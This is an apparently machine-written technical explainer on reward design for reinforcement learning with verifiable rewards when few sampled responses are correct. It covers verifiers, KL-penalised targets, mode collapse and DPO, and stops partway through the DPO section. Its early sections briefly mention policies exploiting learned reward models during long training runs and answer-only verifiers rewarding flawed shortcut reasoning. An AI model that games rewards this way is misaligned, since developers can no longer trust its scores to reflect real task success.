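# Reward Design for Checkable Tasks When Few Responses Are Correct

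## What are checkable tasks, and what changes when correct responses are rare?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a program can check the result. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt correct or incorrect, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the name to Tülu 3, an openly documented model that Lambert helped build. It credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 with the first successful uses at scale.

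The method needs successes to learn from. Easy problems produce plenty of them, and the details of the scoring matter little. On a hard problem, perhaps one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and the designer must decide how much weight to give it relative to the other ninety-nine.

### Responses and verifiers

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and a sampling program draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. A model with fixed parameters therefore defines, for each prompt x, a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses y, which reinforcement learning calls a *policy*. Two responses drawn from it for the same maths problem will usually differ in wording and may well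 differ in their answers.

A response includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer, but a *verifier* often checks only the answer. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It works through the addition and marks 77 as its answer by putting it in a box. The verifier extracts the number with a simple pattern-matching rule, compares it with the stored answer, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier runs what the model wrote. A function for Fibonacci numbers gets a 1 if it returns the right values for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The verifier doesn't need a stored solution, since many different programs can pass the same tests. When a model writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic, so it checks the whole argument and not only the conclusion.

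When only the final answer is checked, the reasoning does not affect the score. A response that omits the prime 13 and then reaches 77 through an addition error scores as well as one with sound reasoning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this explicit by treating the reasoning as a hidden variable, so the probability of a correct answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the reasoning texts that end in it.

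Verifiers also make mistakes. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points to faulty answer extraction and matching as a source of wrong verdicts, even in mathematics. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) distinguishes whether a response is correct from whether the verifier accepts it, and notes that the training objective depends only on acceptance. Much of the theory of reward design assumes that verifiers accept all correct responses and no others, which is a reasonable simplification for arithmetic but less so for code checked by three unit tests.

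### How this differs from human preference

When a model is asked to explain opportunity cost, another of Lambert's examples, there is no single correct answer, like 77, to compare its response with. Many explanations would be acceptable, and some are clearer or more complete than others. The usual approach is to show people (or another model) two responses, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model*, a network that predicts these judgements as a numerical score. As Lambert stresses, the preferred response is often not correct in any absolute sense, and both responses may be wrong.

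*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 with both rule-based checks and a learned reward model. For reasoning tasks, the team checked boxed answers in mathematics and ran test cases on contest programs. For general requests, they trained a reward model of helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than a set margin. They did not use learned reward models on the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit such models in long training runs. They name writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to construct.

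When correct responses are rare, the more important difference is in the form of the scores. *VAPO* (2025), which introduces a training method from ByteDance, contrasts reward models that return a continuous value, for instance from −4 to 4, with verifiers that return 0 or 1. A reward model still gives sixteen mediocre essays sixteen different scores, so the training algorithm can favour the least bad of them. When sixteen proofs fail, the verifier gives them all 0, and the algorithm has no basis for favouring one over another.

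Some tasks fall between checkable and uncheckable. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies "semi-verifiable" tasks, in which a judge model marks each item of a rubric as satisfied or not. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues that a single correct-or-incorrect verdict is too coarse when a response meets some requirements and misses others.

### Pass rate, reward and distance from the starting model

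The *pass rate* p is the probability that one sampled response to a given prompt is correct. It depends on both the prompt and the policy, so how hard a task is depends on the model and its stage of training. Guo and colleagues report that the average pass rate of R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition during training.

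A related measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If the draws are independent, all k fail with probability (1−p)^k, and so, as Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write it out,

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

At p = 0.01, the chance of at least one correct response is 1% for a single attempt, about 15% for 16 attempts and about 92% for 256. The same model can therefore seem weak or capable depending on how many attempts the measure allows.

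The *reward* is the number that training assigns to a response. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical values as 1 for a correct response and 0 or −1 for an incorrect one. The *reward gap* Δ is the difference between the rewards for correct and incorrect responses, here 1 or 2.

Many methods also restrain the policy from drifting too far from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The standard measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Writing ref(y) for the reference model's probability of response y, and using natural logarithms,

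KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses. A case with only two outcomes shows how it behaves. Suppose the reference model gives probability 0.01 to a correct response and 0.99 to an incorrect one, and training brings the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 × log(50) + 0.5 × log(0.505), or about 1.61. Going only from 0.01 to 0.02 costs about 0.004. Going all the way, so that the policy produces nothing but the correct response, costs log(100), about 4.61.

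*When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives the common objective for 0/1 rewards, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times this divergence. Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. With a reward gap of 1, moving from a 1% pass rate to certainty gains 0.99 in expected reward. In the two-outcome example, the penalty for that move is less than 0.005 at β = 0.001, the setting that Guo and colleagues used. At β = 1 the penalty is 4.61, which exceeds the gain. Developers have moved towards restraining the policy only weakly. Guo and colleagues replaced their reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, and Lambert lists several reasoning models whose developers dropped the penalty.

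### One training update

In each training step the algorithm samples N responses to a prompt. These form a *group*, and K of them are correct. The simplest way to learn from them is REINFORCE, a method from 1992 on which most later ones build. Its estimate of the direction in which to move the model's parameters is

(1/N) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

with the sum running over the N responses. The term ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the gradient of the response's log-probability, that is, the change in parameters that would make response yᵢ more likely. The number Aᵢ in front of it is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets how hard the update pushes. In most of these methods one advantage covers the whole response, so that thousands of tokens of reasoning, good steps and bad alike, share a single number.

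The formula works even though a verifier's verdict jumps from 0 to 1 and can't be differentiated with respect to the model's parameters. The pass rate changes smoothly as the parameters change the probabilities of the responses, and its gradient equals the average of reward times ∇ log π over responses drawn from the policy. Sampling a group of responses gives an estimate of that average.

If the advantage is the 0/1 reward, every incorrect response drops out of the sum. Thrampoulidis and colleagues object that this discards information and makes updates noisy. The usual fix is to subtract a *baseline*, for example the average reward of the other responses in the group. In a group of 16 with one correct response, the correct one then gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each of the fifteen incorrect ones gets 0 − 1/15, about −0.07. The incorrect responses are now each pushed down slightly,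 and their advantages sum to −1, equal in size to the correct response's advantage. Subtracting this kind of baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value.

### When almost every response is wrong

When no response in a group is correct, every reward equals the baseline, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the step except through any KL penalty. If N responses are sampled independently and each is correct with probability p, the chance of such an *all-wrong group* is (1−p)^N.

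| Pass rate p | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.001 | 98% | 94% | 77% |

Guo and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, for a total of 512. If every question in the batch had a pass rate of 0.01, about 27 of the 32 groups would be all-wrong, and the batch would contain only about five correct responses. Quadrupling the group size to 64 lowers the share of all-wrong groups from 85% to 53%, but it also quadruples the compute per prompt, and the pass rate stays at 0.01. Using 64 samples on four prompts with 16 each yields slightly more groups containing a success (0.59 on average) than using them all on one prompt (0.47).

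An all-wrong group also does little to show whether the model can never solve a problem or solves it only occasionally. A model with a 17% pass rate on a problem will still fail sixteen times in a row about one time in twenty. Averaging pass rates over a dataset hides this difference further. If a model solves half the prompts every time and the other half never, its average pass rate is 50%, but it learns nothing from any group, because all-correct groups are as uninformative as all-wrong ones. Plyusov and colleagues give the probability that a group of N responses has mixed rewards as 1 − p^N − (1−p)^N, which is zero when the pass rate p is 0 or 1. Many developers respond by filtering their prompts. Lambert describes the practice of keeping only problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time, which makes training efficient but removes the hard prompts at issue here.

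*VAPO* describes a conflict between finding correct responses and learning from them. The policy has to keep its responses varied enough to find a correct one, but learning efficiently from the few it finds means concentrating on them, which reduces the variety.

When a correct response is found, the reward design must still determine how heavily to weight it. At p = 0.01 and N = 16, a group's own estimate of the pass rate, K/N, is either 0 or at least 6.25%, more than six times the true rate. Updates are therefore rare and disproportionately large, and each may depend on a single response that reached its answer by luck. Weighting that response heavily speeds up learning if its reasoning was sound, but reinforces faulty reasoning if it was not.

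The plain average-reward objective gives hard prompts very little weight. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the update for a prompt with pass rate p is proportional to p(1−p) times the difference between the average gradients of correct and incorrect responses. The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and about 0.01 at a pass rate of 1%. For the same difference in gradients, the update is therefore about 25 times as large at a 50% pass rate as at 1%.

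Incorrect responses are plentiful, but the model learns little from each one. Lowering the probability of one incorrect response shifts that probability to all other responses, and when 99% of those are also incorrect, most of it is likely to go to other mistakes.

### The choices a designer has to make

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) separates two questions that standard methods handle together: which responses should gain probability, and how the parameters should change to achieve this. The separation is useful for thinking about all of these methods because it makes the *target* explicit. The target is the distribution over responses that training would reach if it succeeded completely. One candidate is the filtered distribution, which is the reference model's distribution with the incorrect responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Another is a distribution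 that leaves some incorrect responses with nonzero probability.

How far a KL-penalised policy moves depends on the ratio of the reward gap to β. Doubling both, or adding the same constant to every reward, doesn't change the best policy. But if success earns 1, changing the reward for failure from 0 to −1 while holding β fixed doubles the gap. Some methods don't leave the size of the gap to the designer. For example, GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, rescales the rewards within each group.

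The objective also determines how much hard prompts count relative to easy ones. If the aim is to maximize the average pass rate, raising one prompt from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another from 50% to 51%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes maximizing the logarithm of the pass rate instead, which makes the first improvement count about 35 times as much as the second.

Perhaps the least settled choice is how to treat failures. Training can ignore them, make them slightly or much less likely, or give credit for a partly correct response or for declining to answer. When fifteen of sixteen responses are failures, even a small change in how each one counts can affect training more than any decision about the single success.

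## Which distribution over responses should training aim for?

Suppose a geometry problem has one proof by coordinates and another by similar triangles, and a model occasionally finds each. Training on a 0/1 reward could leave the model writing only the coordinate proof, only the similar-triangles proof, or a mixture of the two, and the expected reward would be 1 in every case. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as flat over all distributions confined to correct responses, since each attains the maximum. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) extends the point to GRPO, which gives all correct responses in a group the same advantage.

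The difference hardly matters to a user who wants one answer to a familiar problem, but it does matter to someone who can make 256 attempts at an unfamiliar theorem, where a rare method may succeed when the usual one fails. A designer who wants the model to keep using rare methods some of the time has to build that preference into the objective.

### What a KL penalty selects

The KL penalty breaks the tie. With r(y) for the reward of response y, the objective is

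J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ ref).

To find the policy that maximises it, define the *tilted distribution*, which reweights each of the reference model's responses according to its reward:

tilted(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Z only makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since log tilted(y) = log ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z, the divergence of any policy π from this distribution is

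KL(π ‖ tilted) = KL(π ‖ ref) − (1/β) Σ π(y) r(y) + log Z,

and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ tilted).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when π = tilted. Maximising reward under a KL penalty therefore means fitting the policy to the tilted distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight of the evidence. DPO, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, is derived from the same target.

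With only two reward values, the tilt multiplies the weight of every correct response, relative to every incorrect one, by exp(Δ/β). As β shrinks this factor grows without limit and the incorrect responses lose all their probability. What remains is the filtered distribution:

filtered(y) = ref(y)/p if y is correct, and 0 otherwise.

Here p is the reference model's pass rate. Dymetman shows why this limit is a natural choice. For any policy π that produces only correct responses,

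KL(π ‖ ref) = KL(π ‖ filtered) + log(1/p).

The last term is the same for all such policies, so the filtered distribution is the one closest to the reference model. Any β > 0, however small, gives a single optimum, but at β = 0 these policies are tied again.

### How large the reward gap has to be

Write μ for the pass rate of the tilted distribution, which is the pass rate that training would reach if it fully succeeded. Correct responses start with total probability p and incorrect ones with 1 − p. The tilt multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(Δ/β), so

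μ/(1−μ) = exp(Δ/β) × p/(1−p).

Taking logarithms, and writing logit(x) for log(x/(1−x)),

**logit(μ) = logit(p) + Δ/β.**

The target therefore depends on the starting pass rate as well as on the ratio Δ/β. Dymetman works out the ratio needed for a 90% target at starting pass rates of 0.1 and 0.5, and notes that a model already at 0.9 needs none at all. The same formula covers harder prompts:

| Starting pass rate p | Δ/β needed for a 90% target | β, if Δ = 1 | Target pass rate if Δ/β stays at 4.4 | KL cost of the 90% target | Ceiling on KL cost, −log p |
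|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.46 | 98.8% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.23 | 90% | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 0.15 | 45% | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 0.11 | 7.5% | 5.89 | 6.91 |

Among hard prompts, each tenfold drop in the starting pass rate adds about 2.3 to the required ratio, so a prompt a hundred times harder needs only about twice the gap. But if a designer uses one ratio for a whole dataset, the target varies with each prompt's starting pass rate. A ratio of 4.4, which suits prompts that the model solves one time in ten, gives a target of about 45% at p = 0.01 and about 7.5% at p = 0.001, so even a perfect optimiser would leave the hardest prompts mostly unsolved.

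The KL cost in the table is the divergence of the tilted distribution from the reference model:

KL(tilted ‖ ref) = μ log(μ/p) + (1−μ) log((1−μ)/(1−p)).

The minimum KL divergence from the base model needed to reach pass rate μ rises with μ, reaching −log p for the filtered distribution at μ = 1, where p is the base model's pass rate. For a prompt with p = 0.01, raising the target from 90% to 100% adds only about 0.8 nats.

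Dymetman recommends choosing μ and deriving β from it, because "90% of responses should be correct" means the same thing for every model, whereas the effect of β = 0.1 depends on the model. This requires estimating p, which Dymetman calls straightforward to do by sampling the reference model. That is true for moderately hard prompts, but at p = 0.001, a thousand samples contain no correct response 37% of the time, and an estimate of zero gives no usable β.

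Many developers have in effect avoided the calculation by using a very small β. Guo and colleagues used a β of 0.001 for R1, so a reward gap of 1 is 1,000 times β. The tilted distribution is then practically the same as the filtered one for any prompt that the model has a measurable chance of solving. GRPO widens the gap further by rescaling 0/1 rewards. In theory, hard prompts are no longer a problem at such settings, but whether training gets anywhere near its target is an open question.

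### Correct responses that start out unequal

Suppose a prompt has two correct solutions, which the reference model produces with probabilities 0.009 and 0.001, for a pass rate of 0.01. At a ratio of 6.8, the tilted distribution gives them probabilities of 0.81 and 0.09, and the filtered distribution gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The tilt multiplies both by the same factor because both earn the same reward, so the split stays at 9 to 1. Making them equally likely would require an extra reward of β log 9, about 2.2β, for the rarer one.

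Both solutions become far more likely than they were. A higher pass rate on a prompt means a higher pass@k for every k, so a policy that reached its target would do at least as well as the reference model at any number of attempts. If pass@256 on the training prompts drops below its starting value, training has missed the target. Some developers have found such drops on benchmarks, though there is much dispute about what they mean.

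The target can still be lopsided. If the reference model gives one correct solution 999 times the probability of another, so does the filtered distribution. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the loss of variety to such targets. They show that with weak regularisation and equal rewards, the target itself tends to concentrate its probability on few solutions, whichever direction of the KL divergence the designer penalises. Their remedy, MARA, changes the objective so that the optimum covers all the high-reward solutions.

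Adding a small bonus to otherwise equal rewards can also shift the optimum sharply. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.02 for the shorter of two correct solutions. At β = 0.001, the tilt then favours that solution by a factor of exp(20), or nearly 500 million. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove more generally that once the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough compared with β, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on that strategy. This holds under a KL penalty or a common alternative, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. The theorem needs a strict lead, so it does not cover exact ties.

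### Why training can still end on one solution

For the two solutions above, a group of 16 responses contains the common one 13% of the time and the rare one 1.6% of the time. Lochab and colleagues describe how such differences grow. The more probable solution appears more often, and each appearance adds an update that raises its probability, so it then appears more often still. A solution with probability well below 1/N eventually appears so seldom that it gets almost no updates of its own, and it loses share as the other grows. The researchers tracked the whole distribution through these stages in a toy policy over a short list of outputs, three of them correct. Even when training started from equal probabilities, GRPO settled on one output at random.

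Larger groups would not remove the problem, because the bias is in the exact gradient too. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that has a separate adjustable score for each outcome. Under plain reward maximisation, the logarithm of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

πᵢAᵢ − πⱼAⱼ,

where π is an outcome's current probability and A its advantage. When two outcomes have equal advantages, the likelier one pulls ahead.

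The effect is large when correct responses are rare. Suppose the remaining 99% of probability in the two-solution example is spread thinly over many incorrect responses. Solving the equation up to a pass rate of 90% gives the common solution almost all of that 90%, while the rare one falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,800. The tilted distribution with the same pass rate would raise the rare solution to 9 in 100. The calculation overstates the rare solution's loss in a real network, where responses share parameters and related solutions often rise together. With 0/1 rewards, the drift also slows as the pass rate nears 1, because the advantage of a correct response shrinks towards zero, although Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable.

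A KL penalty favors keeping variety, but only weakly at the usual settings. Consider a policy that keeps only one approach, which the reference model takes in 1% of its correct responses. Its KL divergence from the reference model is higher than the filtered distribution's by log(100), or about 4.6. At β = 0.001, this lowers the penalized reward by 0.0046. The optimal policy still keeps every approach, but the network may be unable to represent it. In that case, dropping the approaches used in the other 99% of correct responses improves the objective if it raises the pass rate by half a percentage point.

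Dymetman argues that networks often can't. To follow the filtered distribution, a language model must multiply the reference model's probability for each next token by

(chance of ending correct after that token) / (chance of ending correct before it).

To match the filtered distribution on a hard problem, a model must judge at every step how promising each continuation is. Repeating one memorised solution only requires giving high probability to one token after another. For some checks that are simple to state, no model of the usual token-by-token kind can match the filtered distribution.

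Dymetman isolates the effect in a small experiment with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 sequences. The reference model has a pass rate of about 0.35 and can use both earlier tokens when it picks the last one. The policy is a *bigram* model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when it picks the third. With so few sequences, Dymetman could compute the objective and its gradient exactly, so sampling noise can't have caused the results.

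| Δ/β | Entropy of the trained policy | Where its probability went |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 37% on 000, the rest over many sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 97% on 000 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 99.6% on 000 |

The filtered distribution has an entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, of about 2.0. At a ratio of 5, the policy had found the three correct sequences that a bigram model can produce by copying the previous token. At 10, it had also dropped two of those. The six other correct sequences, which hold about 49% of the filtered distribution's probability, had almost no probability left under the policy. The policy's total variation distance from the filtered distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, ended near 0.67, although a bigram policy can get within about 0.37. Eight different random reference models gave the same pattern.

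Dymetman treats this collapse as a failure of the objective, and it is one if policies are judged by how close they are to the filtered distribution. But the bigram policy that best covers that distribution has a pass rate of only 0.39, barely above where training started, while the collapsed policy is right almost every time. No bigram policy has both that coverage and that reliability, so a designer who needs one reliable answer would choose the collapsed policy.

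Limited capacity only partly explains the collapse. When Dymetman gave the policy the same form as the reference model, so that it could represent the filtered distribution, training at large ratios still collapsed. The steep early gain in pass rate drove the policy to a single sequence before it had spread out. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate ratio reduced the collapse considerably, which suggests lowering β in stages.

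Full-size runs show something similar and sometimes worse. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with a KL or a JS penalty. In several runs of each kind of recipe, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. When they prompted the models for particular solution methods, distinct methods had become hard to elicit. The baselines' accuracy did not drop in the same way on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test.

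Much of the narrowing may come from training on prompts that no longer need it. A prompt with one success in a group of 16 has an estimated pass rate of 1/16, and at that rate 256 attempts would all fail less than once in ten million times. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that further updates on such a prompt can't expand what the model can solve but keep concentrating its responses. Restricting updates to problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

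### Aiming at the filtered distribution directly

If a designer wants the filtered distribution, they can try to minimise the policy's divergence from it. The usual direction, KL(π ‖ filtered), is unusable because it is infinite for a language model, which gives every response some probability, while the filtered distribution gives incorrect responses none. The opposite direction, KL(filtered ‖ π), is finite. It becomes large when the policy gives a correct response much less probability than the filtered distribution does, so minimising it favours coverage.

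A simple way to minimise KL(filtered ‖ π) is to sample from the reference model, discard the incorrect responses and train on the rest as ordinary examples. For a prompt at p = 0.01, this discards about 99 of every 100 samples. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (*Whatever Remains Must Be True*, 2025) instead sample from the policy being trained. They also use the *α-divergences*, a family of measures that runs from KL(filtered ‖ π) at α = 0 to KL(π ‖ filtered) as α approaches 1.

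In their method, α-DPG, an incorrect response earns −1 and a correct response y earns

(filtered(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

with a cap of 10. The reward gap is therefore (filtered(y)/π(y))^(1−α), which differs from one correct response to another and changes during training. Suppose the filtered distribution gives a solution a probability of 0.1 and the policy currently gives it 0.001. At α = 0.5 the gap is 10. Once the policy reaches 0.1 the gap is 1, and if it overshoots to 0.4 the gap falls to 0.5. At α = 0.999 the gap stays within about half a percent of 1 throughout, and the method is close to plain REINFORCE.

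At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so filtered(y)/π(y) is 1/p for every correct response. Low values of α therefore give more weight to successes on hard prompts. The size of this effect depends on the estimate of p, which Kruszewski and colleagues take from the four responses in each group. If one of the four is correct, the initial estimate is 0.25 and the gap at α = 0 is 4. If the true pass rate is 0.01, the exact formula would give 100 before the cap. They tried estimating p from 128 samples per problem beforehand and saw no clear benefit.

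They tested the method on theorem proving in Lean, where the proof checker rules out lucky answers. They started with a 7-billion-parameter prover from DeepSeek and a set of 10,000 solvable problems, keeping 200 of the problems for testing. Training ran for 200 steps of 512 responses each, about three passes through the data. They then sampled 256 proofs for each test problem.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
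|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO variant, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| The same with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Training on pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Compared with the starting model, GRPO without a penalty scored almost 15 points higher on a single attempt but 5.5 points lower at 256 attempts, and it was already behind at 16 attempts. Raising α moved the method along much the same trade-off, from broad coverage to high single-attempt accuracy. At α = 0.25, there were only three problems that the starting model could solve and the trained model could not solve within 256 samples. On one theorem that the researchers examined closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof all 16 times.

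The size of the advantage is less certain. On the 200 test problems, the best coverage is only four theorems higher than the starting model's. Neighbouring settings differ by nine theorems, with pass@256 at 86.0% for α = 0.96 and 81.5% for α = 0.97. The starting model already solved the average problem more than half the time, so the test provides little evidence about prompts with a 1% success rate. The researchers note that they tried one task and one model, and that low values of α are unstable without the cap.

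The run with β = 0.1 also shows how far a policy can stay from its target. At its ratio of 10, the target pass rate is above 95% even for a prompt whose initial pass rate is 0.001, but the run's pass@1 was 60.7%. The comparison is loose, because pass@1 was measured on held-out theorems and each training theorem came up only about three times. In a run that short, the number of updates probably limits the pass rate more than the tilted distribution does.

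Changing the direction of the divergence is not enough to prevent collapse or forgetting. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also attribute falling pass@k to the standard KL penalty and propose other divergences, including JS, but Huang and colleagues saw late collapses with a JS penalty too. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove for a simple two-part model that the coverage-seeking direction erases old behaviour entirely when the training data contain only new behaviour.

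Huang and colleagues preserve the mixture of approaches in another way. Their method, Mesh Learning, uses a separate model to suggest four solution strategies for each training problem, and adds a penalty when some strategies gain log-probability faster than others. The penalty is smallest when the probabilities of all four have grown by the same factor since the start of training. The filtered distribution likewise raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor. On the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best baseline, a difference of four problems out of 30. Adding the strategy suggestions to GRPO without the penalty brought no gain.

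### Making correct outcomes equally likely

Sinha and colleagues instead aim for a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. Training reaches it if each outcome's reward is divided by the outcome's probability, since that probability also multiplies the outcome's update. They call this correction *inverse probability scaling*. With 0/1 rewards, all correct outcomes end up equally likely, regardless of their probabilities under the reference model, so the 9-to-1 split from the earlier example becomes 1 to 1.

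In practice, they estimate an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose 8 of 16 responses give correct outcome A, 2 give correct outcome B and 6 are wrong. Each A response gets a reward of 1/0.5 = 2 and each B response gets 1/0.125 = 8, so the total reward is 16 for each outcome. A floor on the frequency limits the reward for a single lucky sample. The ordinary GRPO update then uses the scaled rewards.

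The gains were large on tasks with many distinct right answers. In the HypoSpace benchmark, a model must find as many valid hypotheses as possible, such as all the causal graphs that fit a set of observations. Compared with GRPO, the method raised the share of valid answers recovered from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional reconstruction and from about 10% to 61% on Boolean programs. The method depends on groups large enough to show the differences. With four responses per group, it recovered only 18% of valid answers on the causal task.

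The method would have no effect for most maths problems. If a problem has one right answer and the outcome is defined as the final answer, all correct responses share one frequency and earn the same scaled reward. GRPO then standardises the rewards within the group, which cancels the scaling. To preserve different derivations of the same answer, a designer would have to decide which derivations count as different.

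Lochab and colleagues address that case by adding a penalty to GRPO for uneven probabilities among the correct responses. They argue that an even distribution is more robust. If a change in conditions breaks the more common of two solutions, a policy with a 9-to-1 split keeps 10% of its successes, while an even split keeps 50%. On models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the penalty raised pass@64 on the 2024 AIME by up to 10 points, with competitive pass@1.

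Training can make the correct responses equally likely or keep the reference model's proportions among them. The choice depends on whether those proportions carry information. Suppose a verifier checks only the final answer, and the reference model reaches the correct one by sound reasoning 0.9% of the time and by a flawed shortcut 0.1% of the time. The filtered distribution uses the shortcut in 10% of responses, while a policy that gives the two solutions equal probability uses it in 50%.

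## Can pairs of correct and incorrect responses do the job?

Once a designer has chosen a target, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) can move the policy towards it by training on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled better than the other, with an ordinary classification loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human preferences, such as which of two summaries reads better. A verifier can supply the same kind of label by marking a correct response as better than an incorrect one. The method then runs unchanged, although one of its assumptions suits human judgement better than arithmetic.

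### From comparisons to a loss

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, converts numerical scores into probabilities of winning a comparison. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference in rewards matters. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2.2 gives 90% and a lead of 4.6 gives 99%. The model allows for disagreement, because some judges will always prefer the weaker summary.

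The older procedure was to fit a reward model to such comparisons and then maximise its scores by reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues skip the reward model by running the formula for the best policy π*, the tilted distribution, backwards. Solving π*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. But it has the same value for all responses to a prompt, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one,

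r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) = β [log(π*(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)) − log(π*(y⁻)/ref(y⁻))].

The last step is to put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, replace π* with the policy π that is being trained, and look for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Writing

h = log(π(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/ref(y⁻)),

the DPO loss for one pair is

**−log σ(βh).**

The quantity βh is the reward gap that the policy's current probabilities imply. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so h is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

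A gradient step on this loss gives the preferred response an advantage of βσ(−βh) and the rejected response −βσ(−βh). The size starts at β/2 and shrinks as the implied gap βh widens, falling to 0.01β when the gap is 4.6. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

### Pairs from a verifier

Training on a checkable task proceeds in rounds. The verifier marks a group of responses, then the algorithm draws one correct response as y⁺ and one incorrect response as y⁻ and takes a step on the DPO loss. After some number of steps, it collects new responses from the updated model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on mathematics this way in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They credit *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang and colleagues, 2024) with showing that repeated rounds of DPO on verified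 answers can improve step-by-step reasoning.

### When the correct response always wins

If 90% of judges prefer summary A to summary B, the average loss is lowest at an implied gap of 2.2, where the model predicts a 90% chance that A wins. A wider gap would lower the loss on the judges who chose A but raise it by more on those who chose B, so disagreement among judges limits the gap.

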